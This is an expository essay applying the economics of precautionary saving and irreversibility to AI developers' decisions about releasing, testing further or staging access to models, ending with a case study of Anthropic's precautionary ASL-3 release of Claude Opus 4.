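If people mind a given gamble less as they get richer, A′ is negative and P is larger than A. Most economists find that assumption plausible, since a rich person has less need to insure against a small loss. The assumption implies prudence, although a saver can be prudent without it.

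These formulas use one function, u, to describe both a person's attitude to risk and their willingness to move spending between periods. Kimball and Weil separate the two in *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities*. They find that if risk aversion falls with wealth, the precautionary motive is still stronger than risk aversion, no matter how willing the person is to move spending between periods. The gap is larger for people who are more willing to do so.

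### Risky income and risky returns

*The Effect of Uncertainty on Saving Decisions* (Sandmo, 1970) distinguishes uncertainty about income from uncertainty about the return on savings. This distinction explains two earlier remarks that seem to contradict each other. Kenneth Boulding, who was discussing uncertain income, expected a man with a safe job to save less than a man with an uncertain one. Alfred Marshall, who was discussing uncertain returns, wrote that insecurity made people thriftless in early times because a stronger man might take whatever a peasant had saved.

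Sandmo proves that greater income risk raises saving if the saver has what he calls decreasing temporal risk aversion, which means becoming more willing to gamble with future consumption as future consumption rises and present consumption falls. He increases the risk by stretching the possible incomes and then shifting them back to the same average, so incomes of 10 or 20, for example, become 9 or 21.

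Uncertain returns make it more important to have a reserve, but saving more also exposes the saver to more of that risk. When marginal utility has a constant elasticity α, as in u′(c) = c^(−α), riskier returns raise saving if α is above 1 and lower it if α is below 1. The two effects cancel when α equals 1, which is logarithmic utility. If second-period consumption is savings S times a random return R, then log(SR) = log S + log R, so the risk does not affect the choice of S. A positive third derivative of utility is therefore enough for income risk to raise saving, but not for risky returns to do so.

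This distinction makes the theory hard to test on real households. Farmers and business owners have less stable incomes than employees and save more. They may be saving as a precaution, but Sandmo warns that their future income depends partly on how much they put into the business. Their behaviour may therefore reflect risky returns, and the theory doesn't predict whether those raise or lower saving.

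### A saver who sees a noisy signal

The following model is a worked example, not a published result. It keeps the two periods, with no interest, and gives the saver exponential utility:

u(c) = −exp(−γc) / γ

Risk aversion and prudence then both equal the constant γ (gamma). Future income has a normal prior with mean m and variance τ². Before choosing c₁, the saver sees a signal s, such as an employer's hint about next year's pay, which equals future income plus normal noise with variance σ². As before, shrinkage gives a normal posterior, with mean ŷ = m + λ(s − m) and variance v = λσ², where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

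For a normal variable, the expected value of exp(−γy) is exp(−γŷ + γ²v/2). The condition u′(c₁) = E[u′(c₂)] therefore becomes

exp(−γc₁) = exp(−γ(w − c₁ + ŷ) + γ²v/2)

Taking logarithms and solving for c₁ gives

c₁ = (w + ŷ)/2 − γv/4

The saver estimates income by shrinkage, splits the expected total equally between the two periods, and then moves γv/4 of spending from the first period to the second. This transfer is the saver's entire precaution, separate from the shrinkage in the income estimate. The remaining uncertainty has the same effect as a known income cut of γv/2, half of which comes out of first-period spending.

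Suppose wealth and the prior mean are both 10, the two variances are 1 and γ is 2. Then λ is 0.5, v is 0.5 and the precautionary term is 0.25. (With spending of about 10, this is an extremely strong dislike of risk, chosen to make the effects easy to see.)

| Rule | c₁ after a signal of 12 | c₁ after a signal of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 11 | 9 |
| Shrinkage alone | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Shrinkage with precaution | 10.25 | 9.25 |

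After good news, shrinkage and precaution both reduce spending. After bad news, shrinkage increases spending because it makes the news look less bad, while precaution still reduces it. With these numbers, shrinkage has the larger effect whenever the signal is below 9, so the prudent saver spends more than someone who takes the signal at face value.

### What each rule loses

A saver who knew y would consume (w + y)/2 in each period. Any other rule misses that amount by some δ (delta) in the first period and by −δ in the second, and total utility is

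−(2/γ) × exp(−γ(w + y)/2) × cosh(γδ)

where cosh(x) is the average of exp(x) and exp(−x). It equals 1 when there is no miss and rises equally in both directions. The middle factor is larger when income is low, so misses count for more when the saver is poor. The best way to allow for this is to weight each income by exp(−γy/2). If income is normal with mean ŷ and variance v, the weighted distribution is also normal, with the same variance and a mean of ŷ − γv/2.

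The welfare loss of a rule is the wealth a fully informed saver would have to give up to be no better off than someone using it. If δ is normal, with mean μ and variance V after the weighting, the formulas above give

welfare loss = γV + (2/γ) × ln cosh(γμ)

The first part comes from the spread of the misses and the second from their average.

- The raw-signal rule misses by half the noise. The noise has nothing to do with income, so the weights make no difference, μ is 0 and the loss is γσ²/4.
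- Under shrinkage with precaution, V is v/4. The extra saving brings μ to exactly 0, and the loss is γv/4.
- Shrinkage alone has the same V, but its μ is γv/4. The saver spends too much in the first period in the cases that matter most. The loss is (2/γ)[ln((1 + exp(γ²v/2))/2) − γ²v/8].

With both variances equal to 1, the losses are:

| Rule | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw signal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
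| Raw signal plus fixed extra saving of γv/4 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 1.66 |
| Shrinkage alone | 0.14 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| Shrinkage with precaution | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ignoring the signal, with precaution | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When γ is 2, shrinkage removes 0.13 of the raw-signal rule's loss of 0.50, and precaution removes another 0.12. When γ is 1, shrinkage accounts for nearly all of the reduction. When γ is above about 3.1, shrinkage alone does worse than using the raw signal, much as it did in the release example when the trigger was left unchanged.

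Saving extra as a precaution helps only a saver who also shrinks the signal. If someone who uses the raw signal saves a fixed extra amount k, the spread of the misses stays the same and μ changes from 0 to −k. The loss rises by (2/γ) × ln cosh(γk), which is positive for any k other than zero. The raw-signal rule's errors fall equally on the two periods, so first-period spending is too high exactly as often as it is too low. Extra saving makes lean first periods leaner, which does more harm than the extra money does good in lean second periods.

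The weighted incomes explain this result, which seems odd because the raw-signal saver is just as prudent and faces more uncertainty. With γ at 2 and a prior mean of 10, the weighted averages of income and of the signal are both 9. A fully informed saver with an income of 9 consumes 9.5, and so does a saver who believes a signal of 9. Shrinking the signal toward the prior raises the estimate to 9.5 and consumption to 9.75, and the precautionary cut of 0.25 brings consumption back to 9.5. The raw-signal saver overreacts to bad news and so already cuts spending enough, on average, in the cases that matter most. A saver who believed the raw signal and also set aside γσ²/4 for the noise would lose 0.93.

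These results assume that the prior is right. If the prior mean is wrong by one standard deviation in either direction, the loss from shrinkage with precaution rises from 0.25 to 0.37. If it is wrong by more than about 1.5 standard deviations, using the raw signal is better. A saver who thinks the prior standard deviation is half its true size loses 0.51, as does one who thinks it is twice its true size. The first shrinks the signal too much and keeps too little in reserve, and the second does the opposite. In the release example, exaggerating the danger was safer than understating it, but extra caution doesn't help these savers, because spending too little now hurts them as much as spending too little later.

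### Income with parts the saver can't see

Real savers get a new signal with every pay cheque. Suppose someone's income rises by $1,000 this year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a saver with a very long horizon should spend about $48 more a year if the increase is a one-time bonus, but the full $1,000 more if it is a permanent raise. A saver who can't tell which it is has to estimate how much of the increase will last.

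In *Precautionary saving and partially observed income* (Wang, 2004), labour income has several components that last for different lengths of time, and the saver sees only the total. The saver estimates the components with a Kalman filter, a method that repeats the shrinkage step each time new income arrives. The error in these estimates is itself a risk, and Wang shows that the larger the error, the more precautionary saving it adds. Allowing for this risk lowers consumption at first and raises it later. Wang also derives a formula for the utility a saver loses by ignoring this risk.

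In the two-period example, the prudent saver also consumes less than the fully informed one in the first period and more in the second, by an average of γv/4 each time. When γ is 2, the difference is 0.25 in each period. The higher consumption later doesn't make the prudent saver better off, because a fully informed saver could have saved the same amount and chose not to.

According to Wang (2009), in *Optimal Consumption and Asset Allocation with Unknown Income Growth*, earlier studies of partly observed income all assumed a certainty-equivalent consumption rule. That assumption excludes this effect, so the studies did not find it.

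Wang's 2009 model concerns savers who don't know how fast their income will grow. Growth is either high or low, and the saver holds a belief p that it is high. When income is higher or lower than expected, the belief moves by an amount proportional to

δ × p(1 − p) / σ

where δ is now the gap between the two growth rates and σ is the volatility of income. A saver who thinks the chances are even changes their mind almost three times as much as one who is 90 percent sure, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and 0.9 × 0.1 is 0.09. Precautionary saving from this source is higher when the saver is less certain.

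The formula also implies that more volatile income reduces the risk from learning, because past pay then contains less information about growth and beliefs change less. In the two-period example, a noisier signal always calls for more precaution. The results differ because the two-period saver learns the truth in the second period regardless of the signal, while Wang's saver may have only pay cheques to learn from for years. Volatile income still calls for ordinary precautionary saving, so more volatility could raise or lower saving overall. If growth can switch between high and low, news about it matters for a shorter time, which further reduces the risk from learning.

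### Savers who don't know how long good times last

A saver may also be unsure about the odds of good and bad times. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) studies households in an economy that alternates between expansion and recession. Each household believes that one of two sets of odds is correct but doesn't know which. Under the true odds, which come from the US record of recessions since 1947, an expansion lasts 69 months on average and a recession about 10. Under the false odds, an expansion lasts 5 months on average and a recession about 3.

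Households update their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Each month that an expansion continues multiplies the odds in favour of the true alternative by 0.9855/0.8, or 1.23, so a year multiplies them by about 12. A switch to recession divides them by nearly 14, which undoes more than a year of learning. Ma and Zhang find that consumption is volatile early on because households respond to these swings in belief as well as to changes in income.

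In the simulations, households that are still learning consume 12.4 percent less in the first period than fully informed households under one prior, and 17.2 percent less under another. The gap closes as they learn. Eventually they consume more than the informed households, because they still have the wealth they built up while they were worried. That larger reserve also makes their consumption steadier than that of the informed households.

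In an expansion, households that are still learning spend less than informed households at every level of wealth, because they fear the expansion will end soon. In a recession, the poorest of them spend slightly more than informed households because they overestimate the chance of a quick recovery, but the richer ones still spend less.

The percentages are a poor guide to real households because Ma and Zhang assigned the variation in individual households' incomes to the two states of the whole economy. As a result, the persistent part of income in a recession is less than 1 percent of its level in an expansion. The false odds also lower long-run expected income by about 31 percent, because they put the economy in recession 40 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent under the true odds. Some of the early drop in consumption must therefore come from expecting less income, which would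 make even a quadratic saver cut back. The simulations don't separate this effect from precaution.

The result that learners end up richer depends on the false alternative being the less stable one, and isn't a general property of learning. If households had given weight to odds that were better than the truth instead of worse, the same reasoning suggests that they would have overspent at first and had less wealth later.

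Savings in this model also earn a risky return. Ma and Zhang use constant relative risk aversion of 2, which corresponds to an α of 2 in Sandmo's analysis, so this risk also increases saving. It would reduce saving if α were below 1.

Ma and Zhang's households expect to keep learning and take that into account when they choose how much to save. Many economists use a simpler method called anticipated utility, in which savers update their beliefs each period but plan as if they would never learn anything more. This makes the calculation much easier but leaves out the risk that savers' beliefs will change. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (2025) traces the method in macroeconomics to Cogley and Sargent (2008).

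### What the size of the precaution depends on

The term γv/4 contains only the variance because income in the example is normal. With exponential utility and any other distribution, the extra saving is

(1 / 2γ) × ln E[exp(−γ(y − ŷ))]

Suppose γ is 2 and the posterior variance is 0.5, as before, but income has a 10 percent chance of falling 2.12 short of the estimate and a 90 percent chance of exceeding it by 0.24. The extra saving doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. If the rare event is a windfall of 2.12 instead, the extra saving is only 0.09. *Does Calibration Pick the Right Model?* (2026) examines this problem with earnings data. It gives its earnings models the same covariances, which economists often use to fit such models, and compares the wealth that savers hold under each. The covariances don't determine how far earnings can fall or how soon they recover, and precautionary wealth depends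 on both.

Borrowing limits also matter. The saver in the example can borrow freely against future income, so someone with wealth of 10 can spend 11 after a signal of 12. Without borrowing, all three rules would give 10 after that signal, so shrinkage and precaution would make no difference. Ma and Zhang's households can't borrow, and each spends everything it has when its wealth is below a level that depends on its beliefs.

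Over more than two periods, a borrowing limit can produce precautionary saving even with quadratic utility. Someone at the limit spends any extra wealth at once, so the marginal value of wealth falls quickly as wealth rises, while someone with more wealth spreads the extra over several periods, so it falls more slowly. The marginal value of wealth is therefore convex, and this convexity makes uncertainty raise saving.

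The timing of news also has an effect. Feigenbaum, in *Information Shocks and Precautionary Saving*, shows that saving against a future income shock depends, to a close approximation, on how much the saver's expectation of it may change in each period before it arrives. Two people with the same income risk may therefore save different amounts if one of them will find out sooner. (The "precautionary effect" that De Lara (2018), in *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"*, studies is something else, a reduction in consumption now because information is coming later.)

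A saver who doubts the whole model may want a larger reserve than any single prior implies. Luo and Young (2016) study consumers who receive noisy signals and also fear that their model of income is wrong. After a loss of wealth, these consumers cut spending by more than the standard exponential model predicts. They may also distrust the filter they use to interpret the signals, and use a version designed to work even when its assumptions fail. Ma and Zhang's households don't need this protection, because the true odds are always one of the two possibilities they consider.

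Finally, v is the variance that remains after the saver has used all their information, and it may be much smaller than the variance an outsider sees. Guvenen and Smith estimate that people know a substantial amount about their own income growth and that partial insurance smooths about half of the shocks to their income. They conclude that the uninsurable lifetime risk people perceive is substantially smaller than most macroeconomic models assume. An economist who put the full variance of measured income into the formula would therefore overestimate precautionary saving.

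## Choosing between release now, more testing and release in stages

A developer whose model gets a worrying test score can usually delay the release and test again. It can also release the model to a few users first. The value of each option depends on how much the developer will learn and whether it can still act on what it learns.

### What another test is worth

The value of a test is how much it reduces the expected loss. In the running example, halving the noise from 10 to 5 raises the trigger from 57 to 62. The developer would then needlessly hold 12 percent of its models and unsafely release 0.04 percent, which lowers the expected loss from 0.41 to 0.16. The better test is therefore worth 0.25, and the developer should use it if the extra delay is less than about a quarter as bad as a needless hold. Averaging four runs halves the noise of a single run, provided each run uses fresh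 tasks.

That figure is an average over every score the developer might see. The developer usually decides whether to test further after seeing the first score. The table shows the value of three more runs at that point.

| First score | Best action now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after three more runs | Value of the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Release | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 50 | Release | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
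| 57.1 | Either | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 62 | Hold | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 80 | Hold | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| 90 | Hold | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

More testing is most useful near the trigger, where new results are most likely to change the developer's decision. Three more runs have a 74 percent chance of justifying release after a score of 62, but about a 3 percent chance after a score of 90.

Whether testing delays release also depends on the first score. At 62, the developer would hold the model anyway, so testing adds work but no delay. At 50, it would otherwise release the model now, so testing delays the release. If a needless hold means 26 weeks without the model, a value of 0.16 justifies waiting about four weeks (0.16 × 26).

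### Tests that cannot change the decision

A test doesn't help a developer decide whether to release a model if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. Suppose outside experts offer to try to misuse the model that scored 62, and that they pass 90 percent of safe models and 45 percent of dangerous ones. The chance that the model is dangerous is now 2.4 percent. A fail would raise it to 12 percent, and a pass would lower it to 1.2 percent, which is still above the 1 percent limit. The developer would hold the model either way, even though the test is informative.

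Two such exercises can be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone, so a developer should value a testing programme as a whole. If the exercises' errors are independent, two passes reduce the chance of danger to 0.6 percent, which is low enough to release. Planning both exercises and releasing only if the model passes both cuts the expected loss from 0.98 to 0.66. The second pass adds much less if both teams would miss the same problem.

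### Testing until the model passes

Retesting until a model passes undoes the safety margin. For a model with a true capability of 70, testing ten times instead of once raises the chance of at least one score below the trigger of 57 from 10 percent to about 65 percent. In *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, Cho and Sun (2026) prove more generally that if every check has at least a probability c of wrongly passing, the chance of a wrong pass within T checks is at least 1 − exp(−cT), which approaches 1 as T grows.

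Using all the results instead of only the best one removes most of the problem. A developer can update its posterior after every run and stop as soon as the chance of danger falls below 1 percent. That figure is correct no matter how the developer decided when to stop, but only if the prior is right.

Sequential tests based on e-values limit the chance of releasing a dangerous model without requiring a prior. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when the model is dangerous. The developer multiplies the e-values from successive runs and releases the model if the product ever reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, a dangerous model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching that threshold, however long testing continues.

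For the running example, one suitable e-value compares how likely a score s is from a model at 50 with how likely it is from a model at 70:

e = exp(−(s − 50)²/200) / exp(−(s − 70)²/200) = exp((60 − s)/5)

A score of 50 multiplies the evidence by 7.4, so two such scores are enough for release. A score of 62 multiplies it by 0.67, and the model would then need, for example, two scores of 51.5. With 2.3 percent of models over the line, unsafe releases would add at most 0.023 × 0.05 × 99, or about 0.11, to the expected loss. But the developer would keep most models between 60 and 70 on hold, because their scores usually reduce the evidence.

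The guarantee covers noise but not bias. If weak elicitation lowers every score by 5 points, the limit on false releases for a model whose true score is 70 rises from 5 to 22 percent. If it lowers every score by 10 points, the model averages 60 and the logarithm of the product fluctuates with no trend. The product will then eventually pass 20 if the developer keeps testing.

### A trial on single outputs

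Cho and Sun apply e-values to releasing single outputs, not models. Their system writes a program, checks it with an imperfect test, revises it and has to decide when to release it. They want to limit how often the system releases a program for a task it can't solve.

Nobody knows the probability distribution of the checker's scores, so the likelihood ratio above can't be calculated. Cho and Sun instead collect wrong programs that scored well. They give each new score a p-value, which is the share of this pool that scored at least as high, with a small correction. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct if many wrong programs have matched it. They then convert the p-value to an e-value.

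One experiment tried this on Python problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which had ten attempts at each problem. The checker ran 30 visible tests per problem, and another 70 hidden tests determined whether the program was correct. Of the 170 wrong programs in the pool, 24 had passed all 30 visible tests, so even a program with a perfect score could not get a p-value below 0.146.

| Stopping rule | Released on 30 unsolved problems | Released on 148 solved problems |
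|---|---|---|
| Model appears confident | 77% | 78% |
| Scores are high and stable | 23% | 93% |
| One p-value below 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| E-values, false-release limit of 10% | 0% | 77% |

The single p-value rule could never release anything at this limit, since no score could give a p-value below 0.146. The e-value rule could, because evidence from repeated good scores added up, but it needed 6.3 attempts on average. On one problem, the program passed 29 of the 30 visible tests on all ten attempts but was wrong every time. The evidence reached 5.5, short of the 10 needed for release.

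The safety result comes from 30 problems, with no false releases. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, which is the limit the method was meant to guarantee. The guarantee also assumes that wrong programs in use don't score better than those in the pool. Cho and Sun show that small departures from this assumption compound with each attempt.

An AI developer would find the method hard to copy for whole models, because it requires a pool of models that are known to be over the danger threshold but got reassuring scores. Few developers can have more than a handful of these.

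### Waiting when a release can't be undone

Developers also learn from sources other than their own tests, such as new research or other companies' models. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more should be slower to do something irreversible. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

In a two-period version of the release decision, a safe model brings a gain of 1 in each period it is in use, and a dangerous one brings a loss of 99. The model has a probability p of being dangerous. If nobody will ever learn more about whether it is dangerous, the developer should release it now when p is below 1 percent, as before.

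Now suppose everyone will know after the first period whether the model is dangerous, and a release is permanent. The expected results are

release now: 2 × (1 − p − 99p)

wait, then release only if safe: 1 − p

Releasing now is better only if p is below 1/199, or about 0.5 percent. With the original test, this lowers the trigger from 57 to 54. At a p of 0.75 percent, for example, the expected gain is 0.50 from releasing now and 0.99 from waiting. If no news were coming, waiting would gain only 0.25. The difference of 0.74 between waiting with and without news is the option value of waiting.

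The developer's extra caution comes from the uncertainty it expects to resolve, whereas a prudent saver's extra saving comes from the uncertainty that remains after the signal. The developer here adds up expected gains and losses, so it has neither prudence nor any dislike of risk. Its present uncertainty is also the same whether or not news is coming.

De Lara gives a way to predict the direction of the effect. Someone who expects news maximises the same objective as someone who doesn't, plus the value of the news, which can depend on the first action. In the example, the news is worth 0.74 to a developer that waited and nothing to one that has made a permanent release, so expecting news favours waiting. If the developer could withdraw the model, the news would be worth 0.74 either way and shouldn't affect the first decision.

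### When expected learning calls for less restraint

The first action may also affect later welfare directly, as when pollution builds up. The economist Larry Epstein gave a general condition in 1980 for whether expected learning raises or lowers the first action, but it is hard to apply. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out what it requires in a model of a product that may turn out to be toxic. Society consumes c₁ now and c₂ later. Each unit still in the environment does an unknown amount of damage x, and scientists will report some evidence y about x between the two periods. Society maximises

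u(c₁) + E[ max over c₂ of E[ v(c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂)) | y ] ]

where v is the utility of later consumption and δ is now the share of c₁ that remains toxic.

Better expected science has two opposing effects on c₁. It lets society adapt its later consumption to the true danger, which makes it better off on average and so more willing to consume now. But later consumption will also vary more with the news, and a prudent society prepares for that by consuming less now. Gollier and colleagues prove that the second effect is stronger only if

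prudence ≥ 2 × risk aversion

This condition is demanding. It requires prudence to be twice as large, relative to risk aversion, as it must be for dislike of a given gamble to fall with wealth. If marginal utility is c^(−α), risk aversion is α/c and prudence is (α + 1)/c, so the condition holds only when α is at most 1. With logarithmic utility, where α is 1, expecting to learn doesn't change how much society should consume now. With an α of 2, the value Ma and Zhang used for their households, society should consume more now because it expects to learn.

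The condition is sufficient when the risk is small, when there are only two possible levels of damage, or when utility belongs to a standard family that includes these examples. Gollier and colleagues show that for any other utility function, better information can raise or lower c₁, depending on the risk.

They then add irreversibility by ruling out negative consumption in the second period, so society can't clean up the product faster than it decays. In a simulation with α at 0.5, better information cut present consumption from 10 to 4 without this limit and to less than 2 with it. With α at 2, the two effects opposed each other, and the net effect changed direction as information improved.

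Precautions can be irreversible too. Gollier and colleagues cite work by Charles Kolstad, who assumed that emissions controls could never be relaxed. Under that assumption, expecting to learn more later favours weaker controls now. A developer faces a similar problem if it spends heavily on safeguards it can't use for anything else. Gollier and Treich conclude that, because of such competing effects, keeping options open under uncertainty has only a weak basis in economics as a general rule.

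A developer that compares its options by total expected loss has linear utility, so the condition on prudence doesn't apply. The case for waiting then depends on which decisions the developer can reverse and how it will learn more about the model.

### What a developer can take back

A developer can switch off access to a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall published weights because users have copies. The irreversibility effect is therefore much stronger for published weights.

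It also grows with how long the model will stay in use. If the developer finds out after the first of n periods whether the model is dangerous, the highest acceptable chance of danger for a permanent release is 1/(1 + 99n). With ten periods, that limit is about 0.1 percent, and the trigger falls to 46.

Switching off a hosted model can't reverse a disaster that has already happened or take back a working exploit that the model has written for an attacker. Customers may also come to depend on the model, which would make it harder to switch off. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* makes this point about whole economies, which can change course more easily before many industries rely on the technology. A developer should therefore treat hosted access as reversible only if it would notice the danger early and could cope with the consequences of switching the model off.

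### Learning with time or through use

Economists who model AI adoption disagree about how fast it should be, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that many sectors can adopt while society learns about its risks. In this model, the best path is gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster improvement is a reason for slower adoption.

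Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, points out that one model of AI adoption assumes that learning comes with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that adoption may be irreversible. Both assumptions favour delay. He also discusses Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), who find in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that an unregulated market is unlikely to manage AI's risks in the way that is best for society. In their model, developers can learn from beta testing, which also doesn't require real adoption.

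In Gans's model, a planner can learn whether AI is harmful only from its use. The planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share that has adopted it.

The table applies these assumptions to the two-period release example, with a gain of 1 and a loss of 99 per period. It gives the highest chance of danger at which a full release is right. (Two formulas printed in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its expressions for welfare, so these figures come from the expressions.)

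| | Truth emerges with time | Truth emerges only through use |
|---|---|---|
| Release can be undone | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Release is permanent | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Learning through use doubles the limit for a reversible release because only a developer that has released the model benefits from the news. The developer accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether it can use the model safely in the second. The model that scored 62 has a 2.4 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the limit in all four cases, so the developer should hold it. If there were a third period in which to benefit from the news, the limit for a reversible release with learning through use would rise to 2.9 percent, and the developer should release the model.

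When the developer learns about the model from its use and adoption is permanent, the best choice can be a partial release. In the first period, the developer should give the model to about two-thirds of its users if the chance of danger is 0.75 percent, and to half if it is 1 percent. If the chance is just under 1.2 percent, the developer should give it to about 40 percent of users, even though present evidence suggests the release would do more harm than good on average. Above that level, it should not release the model to anyone.

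The case for learning through use depends on use exposing dangerous models. Gans assumes that full adoption always exposes them by the end of the first period. If it did so only one time in ten, the limit for a reversible release would be 1.05 percent instead of 2 percent, barely higher than with no learning. His assumption fits frequent, visible harms such as misinformation or job losses fairly well, and these are the kind he mainly has in mind. It doesn't fit a rare catastrophe, because the catastrophe itself might be the first clear sign of danger, and months of harmless use would be little evidence that one won't happen.

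Small trials are one way to learn from use while limiting harm. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends them over a pause in development, so that problems appear while the damage can still be contained. Acemoglu and Lensman's proposal, as Quartz describes it, is similar in practice, combining a tax with rules that at first keep the technology to low-risk sectors. Its early stage is mainly meant to limit exposure, whereas the trials are mainly a way to learn.

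### Giving some users access first

A restricted release can be worthwhile even if the developer learns nothing from it. Suppose giving access only to selected users brings half the benefit of a full release and a tenth of the harm. The expected loss is then 0.5(1 − p) + 9.9p. This is lower than the loss from either a full release or a complete hold when p is between about 0.6 and 4.8 percent. In the original example, the single trigger of 57 is replaced by two, at about 54 and 66. The developer should release the model to everyone if it scores below the first, restrict it to selected users if it scores between them, and hold it back completely if it scores above the second. At a score of 62, restricted access has an expected loss of 0.72, compared with 0.98 for a complete hold and 2.36 for full release.

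*The Oracle's Gambit* examines a further advantage for cyber skills, the head start that early access gives defenders. In its game, an AI company first chooses how many weeks to reserve a new model for defenders. Defenders and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. The defenders must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which about 11 percent of computers install each week. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the published patch. Each side's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which model it has. The company's payoff is the defenders' result minus a fixed penalty for each week of delay.

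If attackers and defenders get each new model at the same time, the defenders barely benefit. Moving everyone from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview improves the defenders' result only from −13.8 to −13.2, where 1 is the damage from a week of attacks on completely unpatched computers. It also raises the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34. Both sides work faster, but the attacker has fewer steps, and patches still take as long to spread. With two flaws, the best plan for the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview reserves the new model for defenders for 24 weeks, which improves their result by about 3.5.

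The weekly probabilities come from a single language model, GPT-5.1, playing a panel of five experts that included a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The panel's estimates of how often each model would succeed at each step were based on benchmark results and system cards. For example, the estimated chance of writing a working exploit in a given week was 26 percent for Mythos Preview, up from 14 percent for Opus 4.6.

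Early access was best in 80 to 95 percent of draws, which varied these estimates within the panel's range of disagreement. That range is likely too narrow, because the panel was five copies of one model and they probably share many errors. The draws also kept the loss from delay fixed. There are no public data on that loss, so the paper set it within a range where a temporary head start was the best choice in a test case. The percentages therefore measure how much the result depends on the panel's disagreements, and are weak evidence of how likely early access is to be right in practice.

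The game also assumes that selected users never leak the model, that no competitor releases an equally good one during the window, and that defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got. A leak or a rival release would shorten the head start. The 24-week figure is especially uncertain because the best window was only 12 weeks with one flaw, and it gets shorter as the penalty for delay rises.

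The company in this game knows how capable its model is and learns nothing while defenders have early access. A real developer could use that period to run more tests and watch for misuse, which would make early access more valuable than it is in the game. But the paper's advice applies only to models that a company has already judged fit to deploy, and the developer with a score of 62 is still trying to make that judgement.

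## What developers did when their tests were inconclusive

Since early 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each had models that their tests could not clearly place above or below a danger threshold. In most of these cases, the company released the model with added safeguards without settling whether the model needed them. This is precautionary classification, in which the developer treats a model as above the threshold because it can't show that the model is below it. The public record covers only decisions that companies announced or that leaked, so it probably leaves out some quiet delays and some releases that nobody questioned.

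### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's policy in 2025 grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

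Anthropic tested whether people could plan how to acquire a bioweapon better with Claude than with the internet alone, which anyone can already use. It gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a full plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), two outside firms supplied the participants and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

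Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models reported average scores of 25 percent for the control group, 42 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent with the larger Claude Opus 4. That is an uplift of about 1.7 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times for Opus 4. Anthropic regarded an uplift of up to 2.8 times as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. No model could have reached 5, because even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times the control group's 25 percent.

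Opus 4 was just under the lower figure of 2.8, and the trial was small. Anthropic reported a spread of 13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups and 11 points for Sonnet 4. If these are standard deviations between participants and each group had nine people, the 95 percent interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and about 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4. Only the Opus 4 interval includes 2.8, which supports treating the two models differently. If the figures are standard errors of the averages, both intervals include 2.8, and the trial can't rule out an uplift that high for either model.

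Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards on, and released Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required the safeguards, but could not rule this out because the model did clearly better on the main tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard without being sure that a model needed it. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, acting early also gave the company time to develop and refine the protections.

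Releasing the model with filters causes a much smaller loss than not releasing it, so the posterior-probability rule supports this choice. Suppose that in the running example the filters remove the danger and cause a tenth of the loss of a needless hold. The highest acceptable chance of danger for a release without filters then falls from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent (0.1 / 99.1), so the developer should turn the filters on at much weaker evidence of danger than would justify a hold.

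Anthropic did not estimate the cost of the decision. Its research on an earlier version of the filters found that they added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points. It is still unclear whether Opus 4 needed the filters. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which used models from the same period, found no clear benefit to novices, but its uncertainty interval was wide enough to include a large benefit.

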